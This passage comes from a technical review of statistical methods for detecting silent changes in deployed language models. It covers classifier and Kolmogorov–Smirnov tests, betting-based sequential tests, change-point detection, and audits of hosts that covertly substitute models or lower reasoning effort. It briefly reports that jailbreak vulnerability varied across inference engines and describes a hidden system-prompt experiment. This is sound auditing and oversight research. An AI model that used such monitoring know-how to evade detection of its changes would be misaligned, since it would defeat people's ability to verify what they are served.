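All these methods use part of the data for training, which *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives as a reason to avoid classifier tests on small samples. Training on more of the data improves the classifier but leaves less for testing, which makes the estimate of its accuracy less precise. Cai and colleagues had 22,000 responses per comparison and kept 2,000 for testing, which is enough to detect a true accuracy of 52.8% with 80% power. An even split would have lowered the detectable accuracy to 51.2%, if the classifier had learned as much from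 11,000 training responses as from 20,000. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving at around 10,000 training responses per model, though their models were much easier to tell apart.

### Testing one feature at a time

An auditor can avoid training altogether by measuring a few simple features of each response, such as its length. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, do this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each value x of a feature, let F(x) be the share of a version's responses with a value of at most x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two versions:

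D = max_x |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

If a classifier may use only one cutoff, such as "more than 200 words means new", its best accuracy is ½ + D/2.

Dima and colleagues generated 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets with each of five older OpenAI models. They first measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to the small model GPT-2. Between text-davinci-003 and its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, D was 0.365, so perplexity alone would identify the source of a text 68% of the time. None of the five null tests detected a change, and D was at most 0.015 in each.

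To see how small a change the test could detect, they mixed texts from these two models and compared mixtures with slightly different proportions. Word count, the most sensitive feature, detected a difference of 3 percentage points 97% of the time with 11,000 texts per mixture, and a difference of 2 points 84% of the time with 22,000. Smaller differences were never detected.

A test at the 5% level should raise some false alarms on independent samples, so that "never" is suspicious. The mixtures probably shared most of their texts, which would remove much of the sampling noise. With fresh samples, the line between detectable and undetectable changes would be less sharp, and the 97% would probably be lower.

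Testing many features increases the risk of a false alarm. Dima and colleagues handle this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With this correction, using all the features was nearly as sensitive as using word count alone, and an auditor rarely knows the best feature in advance. They also try Fisher's method, which combines k p-values into

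Ψ = −2 Σ ln p_i

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. This requires independent features, and Dima and colleagues call the three they chose (word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary) only "arguably independent".

The method can also detect a new system prompt. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews with a plain system prompt and 3,000 with an added line calling it the "darkest and saddest LLM ever" and an instruction to ignore that line. The average sentiment score fell from 0.58 to 0.42, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁴. When the line said "brightest and happiest" instead, the score also fell, to 0.48. An auditor could have detected the change but could not have guessed the new instruction from the direction of the shift.

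### Working out what changed

A simple classifier also gives clues about what changed. Logistic regression on word frequencies assigns each word or phrase a weight, and those with the largest weights best separate the models. Sun and colleagues trained one to tell their five chat models apart, and it reached 85.5% accuracy. "Certainly" and "such as" were associated with ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" with Claude.

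The auditor can also read the test responses that the classifier labeled correctly with the most confidence. These are the clearest examples of the difference, though not typical ones. In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiment with computer-generated photographs, the images that the classifier most confidently labeled as fake looked the worst. For large batches, she can have a language model read the responses and describe the differences.

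A classifier may rely mainly on a trivial feature. Lopez-Paz and Oquab found that their classifiers at first separated real from generated photographs almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns in the pixels. They solved the problem by running the test on features from a network trained on natural images. In text, the missing leading space that triggered the Hamming test could have the same effect, allowing a classifier to reach perfect accuracy.

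A classifier that tells two versions apart may be relying on length and formatting. In the comparison of Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B, a classifier using only features such as length, layout and punctuation did as well as one using word choice. An auditor can strip the formatting, cut the responses to equal length and train the classifier again. When Modarres and colleagues removed the opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation from the responses of eight model families, accuracy fell from 81% to 67%, so most of the signal came from other features. The auditor can also ask the models for plain text, which lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4% when Sun and colleagues tried it on four open models. But this changes the prompt, so the auditor would no longer be testing what users normally get.

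If accuracy drops to 50% after formatting is removed, the classifier had probably found only formatting differences. Other changes may still exist, because a classifier that can rely on an easy feature is less likely to learn a subtle one. A word or feature that stands out among thousands may also do so by chance, so before reporting it, the auditor should test that feature alone on new responses from both versions.

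## How can an auditor test repeatedly without piling up false alarms?

The tests described so far compare two batches of responses once. But an endpoint can change on any day, so an auditor who wants to catch silent updates has to test repeatedly, and each test can raise a false alarm. If she runs an independent test each day at the 5% level on a model that never changes, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Over a year she should expect about 18 false alarms. Border inputs, which Chauvin and colleagues designed for frequent checks, make each test cheaper but don't solve this problem.

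### Stricter thresholds

An auditor could apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the overall significance level, here 5%, by the number of tests. For a month of daily tests, each one then has a significance level of 0.17%. To keep 80% power, she needs about twice as many responses per day as for a single test at 5%. For a year of daily tests, the level falls to 0.014%, and she needs about 2.8 times as many. A permutation test at that level would also need at least 7,300 shuffles, because with 1,000 its p-value can't fall below about 0.1%.

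The bigger drawback is that each day's test leaves out the evidence from previous days. Suppose a small, lasting change produces a p-value of 0.1 every day for a month. No single test would raise an alarm, although 30 such independent results would together be overwhelming evidence of a change.

If the auditor pools all the responses so far and repeats an ordinary test after each batch, she uses the earlier evidence but brings back the false alarms. With equal batches and a 5% level, the false alarm rate is about 14% after five looks and 19% after ten. If she never stops, she is certain to get a false alarm eventually. She needs an "anytime valid" test. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) defines this as a test whose false alarm rate stays within the chosen limit no matter when she decides to stop.

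### Testing by betting

One way to build such a test is to bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Suppose the auditor suspects that a new version refuses more often than the old one, and she can still query both:

1. She starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each prompt, she chooses what share of her wealth to stake, say 40%.
3. She sends the prompt to both versions. If only the new one refuses, she multiplies her wealth by 1.4. If only the old one refuses, she multiplies it by 0.6. Otherwise it stays the same.
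4. She raises an alarm if her wealth reaches 20.

If the versions are identical, the factors 1.4 and 0.6 are equally likely, so a bet gains nothing on average. This remains true if she changes her stake from prompt to prompt, as long as she sets it before seeing the responses. Her wealth W_t after t prompts is then an e-value, a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if nothing has changed. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often luck alone can make it large:

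P(W_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. The inequality holds because fair bets can't raise her average wealth above 1. If she stopped betting as soon as she reached 20, and got there more than 5% of the time, her average wealth would exceed 1.

A short run might look like this:

| Prompt | Which version refuses | Factor | Wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | New only | 1.4 | 1.40 |
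| 2 | Neither | 1 | 1.40 |
| 3 | New only | 1.4 | 1.96 |
| 4 | Old only | 0.6 | 1.18 |
| 5 | New only | 1.4 | 1.65 |
| 6 | New only | 1.4 | 2.30 |

For her wealth to pass 20, she would need seven more prompts that only the new version refuses and none that only the old version refuses. If her budget runs out first, she can continue next month from her current wealth.

The faster the logarithm of her wealth grows on average, the sooner she detects a change. If the refusal rate has risen from 10% to 30% on every prompt, a stake of 40% takes about 54 prompts to reach the threshold. That is close to the 59 responses per version that a single fixed-size test needs for 80% power. If the rate has risen only to 15%, the same stake takes about 1,500 prompts, while the best stake, 23%, takes about 520. With this smaller change, a stake of 50% would make her wealth shrink in the long run, even though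 the change is real.

A betting test can detect large changes after only a few queries. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports simulated audits of gateways that secretly replaced Qwen3 8B. When the substitute was another size of the same model, the test stopped after about 8 queries on average, or about 28 if the gateway diverted only 30% of requests. When the substitute was an unrelated model, it stopped after an average of 17 queries, or 68 with 30% diverted. When the diverted requests differed only slightly in temperature, the test raised an alarm within 200 queries in fewer than 1% of runs.

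### A network that learns what to bet on

An auditor rarely knows in advance which way a behavior will shift, or how far. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, let a small neural network choose the bets. A scoring function gives every response a number between 0 and 1, for example its toxicity. Let b be the old version's score on a prompt and b′ the new version's. The network φ assigns a value to each score, always between −½ and ½, and the wealth is multiplied by

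(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where ε is the tolerance, which is zero if the auditor wants to detect any change in the scores. After each batch, she trains the network on all the scores so far to make the wealth grow as fast as possible, and uses it to bet on the next batch. The network never bets on scores it has already seen, so the bets stay fair. Because it can assign any pattern of values to the scores, it can also detect a change that leaves the average the same, such as more responses at both extremes.

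In their main experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on unsafe responses and saved ten checkpoints of each. They compared each checkpoint with its original model in 48 runs of up to 2,000 prompts. Even the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original triggered an alarm in almost 80% of runs, and more distant ones did so after fewer prompts. When both sets of responses came from the same original model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models over 4,000 prompts. A larger null test on ten fine-tuned checkpoints produced two false alarms in 240 runs.

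Richter and colleagues also compared their betting test with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every 25 prompts. The repeated test raised 4 false alarms in 72 runs and the betting test raised 1, but these counts are too small to show a difference between the tests. With independent samples, 160 looks should have produced many more false alarms than 4. There may have been so few because both sets of scores came from the same prompts, which makes them more alike than independent samples would be. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independence, so on such scores it raises fewer false alarms than it is designed to.

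### What the tolerance does

Richter and colleagues define the distance between two versions as the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the average of 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds exp(ε), so dividing by exp(ε) cancels any average gain from a change within the tolerance. With ε = 0.0038, the division reduces the wealth by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts, and a change has to produce enough growth to overcome that reduction.

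The tolerance was set to 0.0038, the distance measured between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. At this tolerance, the test detected all five versions of Llama 3 fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, in every run of 4,000 prompts. The most toxic of these, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version trained to refuse less.

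The tolerance limits false alarms, but the test can miss changes well above it. Richter and colleagues' proof assumes that the wealth can grow whenever the distance exceeds ε, but long-run growth depends on the average of log(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)), which is smaller than the average of φ(b) − φ(b′). When the refusal rate rises from 10% to 15%, the distance is about 0.05, but even the best bet increases the log wealth by only 0.0057 per prompt. With a tolerance of 0.01, the wealth would shrink toward zero although the change is five times the tolerance. This problem doesn't appear in the experiments because Richter and colleagues estimate the distance from the growth of the wealth itself. An auditor can do the same by running the test on two versions whose difference she accepts and using the measured growth per prompt as ε.

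To show that a change is within the tolerance, the auditor has to bet against the hypothesis that it is outside the tolerance. A wealth that never reaches 20 in a test for change is not enough. Zhou, Xie and Liu apply this to the change in a model's accuracy, θ, with a tolerance δ. They declare the change negligible only when one test has rejected θ ≥ δ and another has rejected θ ≤ −δ. Two further tests can show that accuracy improved or worsened by more than δ. Each of the four tests needs a wealth of 40 instead of 20, because for any value of θ there are two ways to reach a wrong decision.

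### The cost of choosing one behavior

Richter and colleagues' network receives only the scores. If an auditor scores toxicity and the new version starts politely refusing medical questions, the toxicity scores may not change, and in that case no number of prompts will reveal the difference. She can score several behaviors and give the network all the scores at once, but only with a single tolerance for the whole set.

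If the auditor wants a separate tolerance for each behavior, Richter and colleagues suggest running separate tests with a Bonferroni correction. She can also divide her initial wealth among the tests, since an average of e-values is itself an e-value. With ten behaviors, each test starts with 0.1, and the total can reach 20 if the wealth in a single test grows 200-fold. That takes about 77% more prompts than testing that behavior alone.

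*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth, and reduces it by learning what to measure as monitoring proceeds. The method looks for the date that best divides past observations into "before" and "after", trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and bets that the next observation will look like "after". It needs no second stream from the old version because it compares the classifier's output on each new observation with the average output on a stored calibration set. The false alarm guarantee is exact only for an infinitely large calibration set, but 30 examples were enough in the paper's experiments.

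They tested this on notes an AI scribe drafted for rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, using data from the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive monitors detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed measure. A classifier on embeddings was among the fastest, probably because the update changed the overall structure of the notes. The data also included doctors' edits, so a change in how doctors worked could have triggered an alarm too.

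### Monitoring commercial endpoints

The fingerprinting system of Leshin and colleagues takes a broad approach. Every few hours, it repeats its 800 short requests, turns the responses into embeddings, and compares them with a baseline from the same endpoint. For each prompt, it computes the energy distance

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

where X and X′ are embeddings of independent baseline responses and Y and Y′ of new ones. This is the squared MMD with the kernel k(a, b) = −‖a − b‖, so there is no σ to choose. The system adds up the distances over the prompts and uses a permutation test to get a p-value.

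It then converts the p-values into e-values so that evidence can accumulate. One standard conversion is e = 1/(2√p), which averages 1 when nothing has changed. A p-value of 0.18 then multiplies the wealth by about 1.18. Eighteen such results in a row would take it to about 20, although none would be remarkable alone. A monitor can therefore eventually detect a small change, such as the drop in temperature that Leshin and colleagues' system took 18 tests to detect. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

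The shared baseline is a weakness because multiplying the e-values counts the same baseline sampling error in every comparison. If the baseline estimate of a single rate is off by two standard errors, later comparisons with equally large samples will be about 1.4 standard errors from zero on average, which is enough for the evidence to build up to a false alarm. Leshin and colleagues don't specify how they combine the e-values, and their validation collected only a few fingerprints before each change, so the system's long-run false alarm rate is unknown.

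In November 2025, they monitored several companies' endpoints for the open model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. The endpoint of Moonshot, which developed the model, never triggered an alarm, while nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered one. DeepInfra may have spread requests over different hardware or software, so that the response distribution varied with the load. That is more plausible than DeepInfra updating the model every few hours. Alarms on such an endpoint are weak evidence of an update unless the baseline covers the usual variation.

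### Detecting when a change happened

A betting test can be slow to detect a change that happens long after the test starts. If both versions refuse 10% of the time and the auditor keeps staking 40% of her wealth, it will typically have fallen to about 0.04 after 200 prompts. If one version's refusal rate then triples, detecting the change takes about 111 more prompts, compared with 54 for a test that starts when the change happens.

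Change-point detection is designed for changes that can happen at any time. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends it for deployed models and suggests that an alarm should trigger an audit or human review. Two classic procedures avoid the problem of lost wealth. If F_t is the factor from the latest bet, they update the evidence M_t as follows:

- CUSUM: M_t = max(M_{t−1}, 1) × F_t
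- Shiryaev–Roberts: M_t = (M_{t−1} + 1) × F_t

CUSUM resets the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Shiryaev–Roberts adds a new bettor with a wealth of 1 at every step, in case the change has just happened.

These fresh starts weaken the guarantee. A monitor that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so the usual aim is to control the average run length, the average number of observations before one occurs. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, prove that an alarm threshold of 1/α keeps this average at 1/α or more. A threshold of 20 would therefore guarantee an average of only 20 observations. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay, as these approximate figures for a rise in refusals from 10% to 30% show:

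| Alarm threshold | Guaranteed average run length | Prompts needed to detect the rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 prompts | about 84 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 prompts | about 125 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 prompts | about 167 |

Each tenfold increase in the run length costs only about 42 more prompts, because the wealth grows exponentially after the change.

### A baseline that drifts with the model

The auditor must also decide whether to keep the original baseline or replace it with recent responses. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows that, in general, a fixed baseline also flags legitimate drift, while a rolling one stops flagging a lasting shift once its window has moved past the change.

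Suppose a provider's updates raise the refusal rate from 4% by half a percentage point each month. Detecting the first increase by comparing one month with the next takes about 25,500 responses per version for 80% power. After a year, the rate is 10%, and comparing that with the original 4% takes only about 280 per version. An auditor who accepts an announced update can start a new baseline to detect the next change, as long as she also keeps the original to detect gradual drift.

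## Which detected differences should count as a behavioral change?

With enough responses, a test will detect any difference it can register, however small. A correct detection can still be of little help, because a provider can alter the distribution of responses without changing the model, for instance by moving it to other chips or updating the software that runs it. The auditor therefore needs to decide in advance which differences to accept.

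### The same weights on different servers

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured the effect of serving software by running five open models on six inference engines, the programs that run a model and return its output. They kept the weights, 16-bit precision, prompts and type of chip the same across engines, and set the temperature to zero. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, Qwen3 30B scored between 91.7% and 91.8% on every engine. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored about 78% on four engines, 73.5% on LMDeploy and 61.9% on Ollama.

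Inference engines round and add numbers in different ways. A tiny numerical difference can change one token, and every later token depends on it. Some engines also process the logits differently by default, which a user could correct. Pape and colleagues found that both causes contributed to differences in output.

The drop in accuracy understates how much the responses changed. Ollama scored 17 points lower than the reference engine, but its answers differed on 27% of the problems. Beyond mathematics, the same DeepSeek model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safety training varied by 8.9 points between engines, a difference an auditor would have missed by dismissing every change in serving software as harmless.

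Commercial hosts differ in the same way. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts of Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B, asking for the most probable token at each step, and no response exactly matched the one from their local copy. Because honest copies of one model can also be far apart in MMD, they say the test "cannot be fully trusted". But the test's results may have been correct, because its null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical, which is often false for two honest hosts.

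### Treating several deployments as unchanged

A composite null hypothesis replaces the single reference with a set C of legitimate configurations. If Q is the endpoint's response distribution and P_c is the distribution under configuration c, the hypothesis is

H₀: Q = P_c for some c in C

The auditor reports a change only if the responses are inconsistent with every configuration in the set. Gao and colleagues' 2024 audit used a small set containing the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the published weights.

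Counting a wider range of behavior as unchanged prevents more false alarms but reduces power. Suppose honest deployments of a model refuse between 4% and 6% of an auditor's prompts, and she collects 500 independent responses. If she uses 4% as her only reference, she can report a change at 28 or more refusals with a false alarm rate of about 5%. But she would then flag an honest deployment with a 6% refusal rate about two-thirds of the time. To keep the false alarm rate to at most about 5% across the whole range, she has to raise the threshold to 40 refusals, which reduces her power to detect a true rate of 8% from 98% to 52%.

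### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) tries to recover some of this power when looking for hosts that secretly send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. The method is based on the idea that an honest host's settings shift all its responses together, while a substitute model produces individual responses that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write.

The auditor needs a local copy of the claimed model, which she uses to score the responses:

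1. For each token t, she computes the surprisal s_t, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the local model gives to that token at temperature T. She also computes the average surprisal H_t that the model would produce at that point, and its variance σ_t².
2. She combines these into one score per response:

   z(T) = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t σ_t²)

3. She picks the single temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This absorbs the shift that the host's settings cause.
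4. She counts the responses with a score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are too many.

If the endpoint served the claimed model at exactly the fitted temperature, the scores would roughly follow a standard normal distribution, and fewer than one response in 200 would typically score above 3. Hosts also apply default system prompts and penalties on repeated words, which produce more outliers. Mei and colleagues therefore simulated audits of honest hosts under 16 to 19 configurations and set the alarm threshold using the one that produced the most outliers. An audit of 200 responses raised an alarm only when the number scoring above 3 exceeded this threshold, which ranged from 5 to 8 depending on the model and the type of request.

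They tested 26 endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B and appeared to be honest. The highest false alarm rate on any of them was 6.9%. To measure power, they mixed real responses from substitute models into responses from the claimed model. With 200 requests, of which a substitute answered 10%, the power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. The results for Qwen3.8-27B show where the method struggles:

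| Substitute for 10% of requests | Power, responses up to 30 tokens | Power, responses up to 400 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B from a third-party host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The two cases hardest to detect involve the previous release of the same model, which is the comparison closest to an ordinary update. On long responses from the developer's platform, the test's power never exceeded 7%, even when a quarter of 400 requests were diverted to the old release. That release was much easier to detect when another company hosted it, so detectability depends on how a host serves the substitute as well as on which model it is.

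Mei and colleagues ran an adapted Hamming test in two settings, with thresholds set on the same configurations, and it never detected the 10% substitution in either. Requests for one API-TAIL audit cost at most 16 cents, and scoring took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

The verdict depends on which configurations the auditor includes. When Mei and colleagues left repetition and presence penalties out of their set, they flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short responses. Their set also includes versions with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so an auditor who considers quantization a breach of contract would need a narrower set. The label "honest" relies largely on the hosts' own descriptions, since nobody inspected the servers.

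The temperature adjustment is better suited to detecting occasional substitution than to detecting an update. An update affects every response, and the adjustment is designed to absorb shifts of that kind. It doesn't absorb all of them. Audits of a Qwen endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt still flagged it 79% of the time with short responses and 99% of the time with long ones. But Mei and colleagues never diverted more than a quarter of the requests, so their results don't show how the test would respond to a complete replacement.

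An auditor of a closed model has no weights to score responses with. She can approximate a composite null by collecting baseline responses on different days and from different regions or hosts, and counting a change only if the new responses differ from all of these samples. However, one of her baselines may already contain a change she would have wanted to know about.

### Rewordings that should not matter

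Small changes to a prompt can shift the responses as much as a change of version. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3 8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. The model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time when the prompt spelled the name "RA Fisher" and 94.8% of the time when the prompt spelled it "R.A. Fisher". (The paper gives two versions of the second prompt, one of which also changes "great" to "a great man".) About 210 responses to each prompt would be enough to detect this difference with 80% power, yet most people would say the two prompts ask the same thing.

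Acharyya and colleagues propose a composite null made of such rewordings. The auditor draws m rewordings of a question, collects r responses to each, and computes the share of "yes" answers p̂_j for each one. If p̂′ is the share for the prompt she wants to test, the statistic is its distance from the nearest rewording:

T = min_j |p̂_j − p̂′|

She reports a difference only if T exceeds a threshold. More rewordings cover more of the harmless variation, but also make it more likely that one estimate lands near p̂′ by chance, which lowers the test's power. With a fixed budget, each extra rewording also leaves fewer responses for the others. The method handles only yes-or-no answers. Acharyya and colleagues use it to compare prompts on one model.

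An auditor who adapted it to versions, by checking whether the new version's rate falls within the old version's range across rewordings, would sometimes miss a real change. Suppose the old version says "yes" between 87% and 95% of the time, depending on the wording, and the new version says it 4 points more often for every wording. A rate that rose from 88% to 92% would still lie inside the old range. Comparing the versions on each wording separately and then averaging the differences would show the shift. The range across rewordings is more useful for judging how large a shift has to be before it matters.

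### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known dispute about what counts as a change began in July 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each snapshot to think step by step and say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. They also asked for solutions to 50 easy programming problems and submitted the responses unedited to an online judge. The share that passed fell from 52% to 10% for GPT-4 and from 22% to 2% for GPT-3.5.

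Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tested the snapshots on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In most cases, neither version carried out the divisions mentioned in its output. The coding score fell because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the judge rejected them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the behavior had changed but that the study offered no evidence of lost capability, meaning what a model can do when suitably prompted.

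Chen and colleagues revised the study within weeks, adding new tasks and more varied questions on 1 August 2023, according to the changelog of their public repository, *LLM Drifts*. On a test set of the primes plus 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. With the text around the code removed, GPT-4's coding score rose from 52% to 70%.

The revision supports the objection about the June version. If its accuracy on primes was still 2.4%, an overall accuracy of 51.1% implies that it got 99.8% of the composites right, about what a model that always says "composite" would get. The same reasoning implies that the March version got about 70% of the composites right, which is hard to reconcile with almost always guessing "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30, so the difference may be due to easier numbers in the revised test.

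The June version also often ignored the instruction to think step by step. On another task, counting "happy numbers", that instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy by 56.6 points in March but only 3.2 in June. This suggests that the June version had stopped following the instruction, but doesn't show whether it could still have solved the problems with a different prompt.

In the coding test, the drop from 52% to 10% is far too large to be sampling noise, even with only 50 problems. The rise from 52% to 70% is less certain, with a p-value of about 0.06 if we treat the two sets of results as independent. So there is strong evidence that the formatting changed, but only weak evidence that the code improved. How much the formatting matters depends on the user. Someone reading the response in a chat window would see a neatly displayed program, but software that ran the response directly would crash.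 Chen and colleagues considered the change a problem because the prompt had asked for code only. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that such drift can break products.

In one of the new tasks, GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27% of 1,506 survey questions in June than in March. As a null test, Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% was a real change.

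### Showing that no change is larger than a tolerance

A statistically significant difference is unlikely to be chance, but it may still be small, and how much its size matters depends on the use. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared seven endpoints for a DeepSeek model with reference probabilities from the developer. All six endpoints run by other companies differed significantly from the reference, while the developer's own did not. Yet the size of the deviation had little detectable relation to accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Seven endpoints are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and Gao and colleagues did find one between MMD and the size of accuracy differences.

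An auditor who finds no significant difference can't conclude that nothing changed. To support a claim of no important change, she needs an equivalence test. Like Zhou, Xie and Liu's betting tests for a negligible change in accuracy, it starts from the hypothesis that the true change Δ is at least as large as the tolerance δ in one direction or the other:

H₀: Δ ≤ −δ or Δ ≥ δ

With samples of a fixed size, she declares the versions equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −δ and δ, which amounts to rejecting each half of the hypothesis at the 5% level. With a tolerance of 2 points, the interval can lead to quite different conclusions:

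| 90% interval for the change in refusal rate | Conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| −1.1 to +1.5 points | Any change is smaller than the tolerance |
| +0.3 to +1.2 points | The rate has risen, but by less than the tolerance |
| −1.0 to +3.0 points | The data can't settle the question |
| +2.5 to +5.0 points | The rate has risen by more than the tolerance |

An ordinary significance test would label the first and third rows "no significant change" and the second and fourth "significant change".

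Showing that two versions behave equivalently takes a lot of data. With a refusal rate of 4% and 500 independent responses from each version, the interval extends about 2 points either side of the estimated difference. Even if the two samples had identical refusal rates, the auditor could not show that the change was below 2 points. She needs about 1,650 responses per version to have an 80% chance of showing this when nothing has changed, and about 6,600 for a tolerance of 1 point. Kaplan's smallest detectable drifts range from 2.5 to more than 20 points depending on the behavior and the model, which suggests that many audits could support only loose claims.

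The auditor should base the tolerance on the consequences of a change and must set it before she sees the results, because otherwise she could widen it until the interval fits. Her conclusion applies only to the quantity she measured. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. An audit with a tolerance of 5 points on accuracy might have declared the versions equivalent, even though the changes would have mattered to a user who relied on particular answers.

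### What caused the change?

Suppose a chatbot starts refusing medical questions. The company may have trained the model to refuse, added a line to the system prompt, or placed a classifier in front of the model. If these changes would all produce the same responses to the auditor's prompts, no test on those responses can tell them apart. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot "prove which component changed or whether the change was intentional". An API-TAIL alarm also looks the same whether it was caused by an added system prompt or a substitute model.

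Information that the provider sends with responses doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI returns a system_fingerprint field that labels the configuration behind a response. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) collected 69,600 of these labels from six model names over two months and judged none of the endpoints stable enough for the label to identify a fixed system, even when the name included a date.

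An auditor can narrow down the cause of a change by varying one component herself. If new refusals appear on the chat page but not in the API, the system prompt or a classifier is a more likely cause than new weights. This evidence is only suggestive, because companies rarely disclose whether both use the same model snapshot. With an open model, she can run the old weights under several candidate system prompts and see which one reproduces the new responses, but a cause she didn't test could explain them equally well.

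*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. Higher effort uses more tokens and so costs more, and a company that resells access can secretly lower it. The auditor sends the reseller the same puzzle twice, in random order, once at the effort she paid for and once at a low effort. If the reseller treats both requests alike, either response is equally likely to be the better one. She bets that the response requested at the effort she paid for is better, and certifies the service if her wealth reaches 20, for which seven wins in a row are enough.

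The method worked on 20 of 27 models. In a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues certified every honest service and wrongly certified 3.7% of those that had lowered the effort. They then ran 89 audits of seven commercial resellers, and 20 audits failed. Nine of the failures looked like lowered effort, and eleven looked like low-effort requests run at a higher effort, which can inflate the bill. The method was impractical for Claude Fable 5.2, where an audit would have cost more than $10. It also could not distinguish between GPT-6 Astra's two effort levels, because the model performed about equally well at both.

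A certificate shows that the paid request got better treatment than the low-effort one, but not that it got the full effort. A reseller that turned "max" into "medium" could still pass, because it would treat the two requests differently. The controlled test included only services that cut the effort to the low setting. When an audit fails in the downward direction, the cause could be lower effort, disabled reasoning or a weaker model. Zhang and colleagues don't try to separate these, because each one harms the customer.

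The gap between the two effort levels also changed over time on a channel that forwarded requests unmodified. For Gemini 3 Flash, it ranged from 7 to 26 points across four dates, mostly because accuracy at low effort varied. A tester comparing against responses saved weeks earlier could have blamed the reseller for this drift. Sending both requests to the same endpoint at the same time avoids that mistake, though a smaller gap makes it harder for an honest service to earn its certificate.

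## How can a language model describe what changed?

A two-sample test gives the auditor a p-value, and a simple classifier can add a list of words that distinguish the two versions, but someone has to read the responses to find out how the behavior changed. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 researchers who work with language models. The researchers often looked at five to ten responses to a prompt and found long lists of responses overwhelming. Ten responses are too few to reveal uncommon behaviors. A language model can read thousands and describe differences that nobody had thought to measure.

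### Proposing descriptions and checking them

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect responses to the same prompts from both versions, and set some of the prompts aside.
2. Show a language model responses from each version and ask how they differ. It returns difference descriptions, such as "the new version adds more warnings".
3. Give a judge each description along with responses to the prompts set aside, without revealing which version wrote which.
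4. Keep the descriptions that fit the expected version clearly more often than the other.

The check is necessary because a language model asked for a difference will usually produce one, even if the responses differ only by chance. Checking is also easier to do on a large scale than proposing, because the judge needs only one or two responses at a time, while the proposer has to take in many at once.

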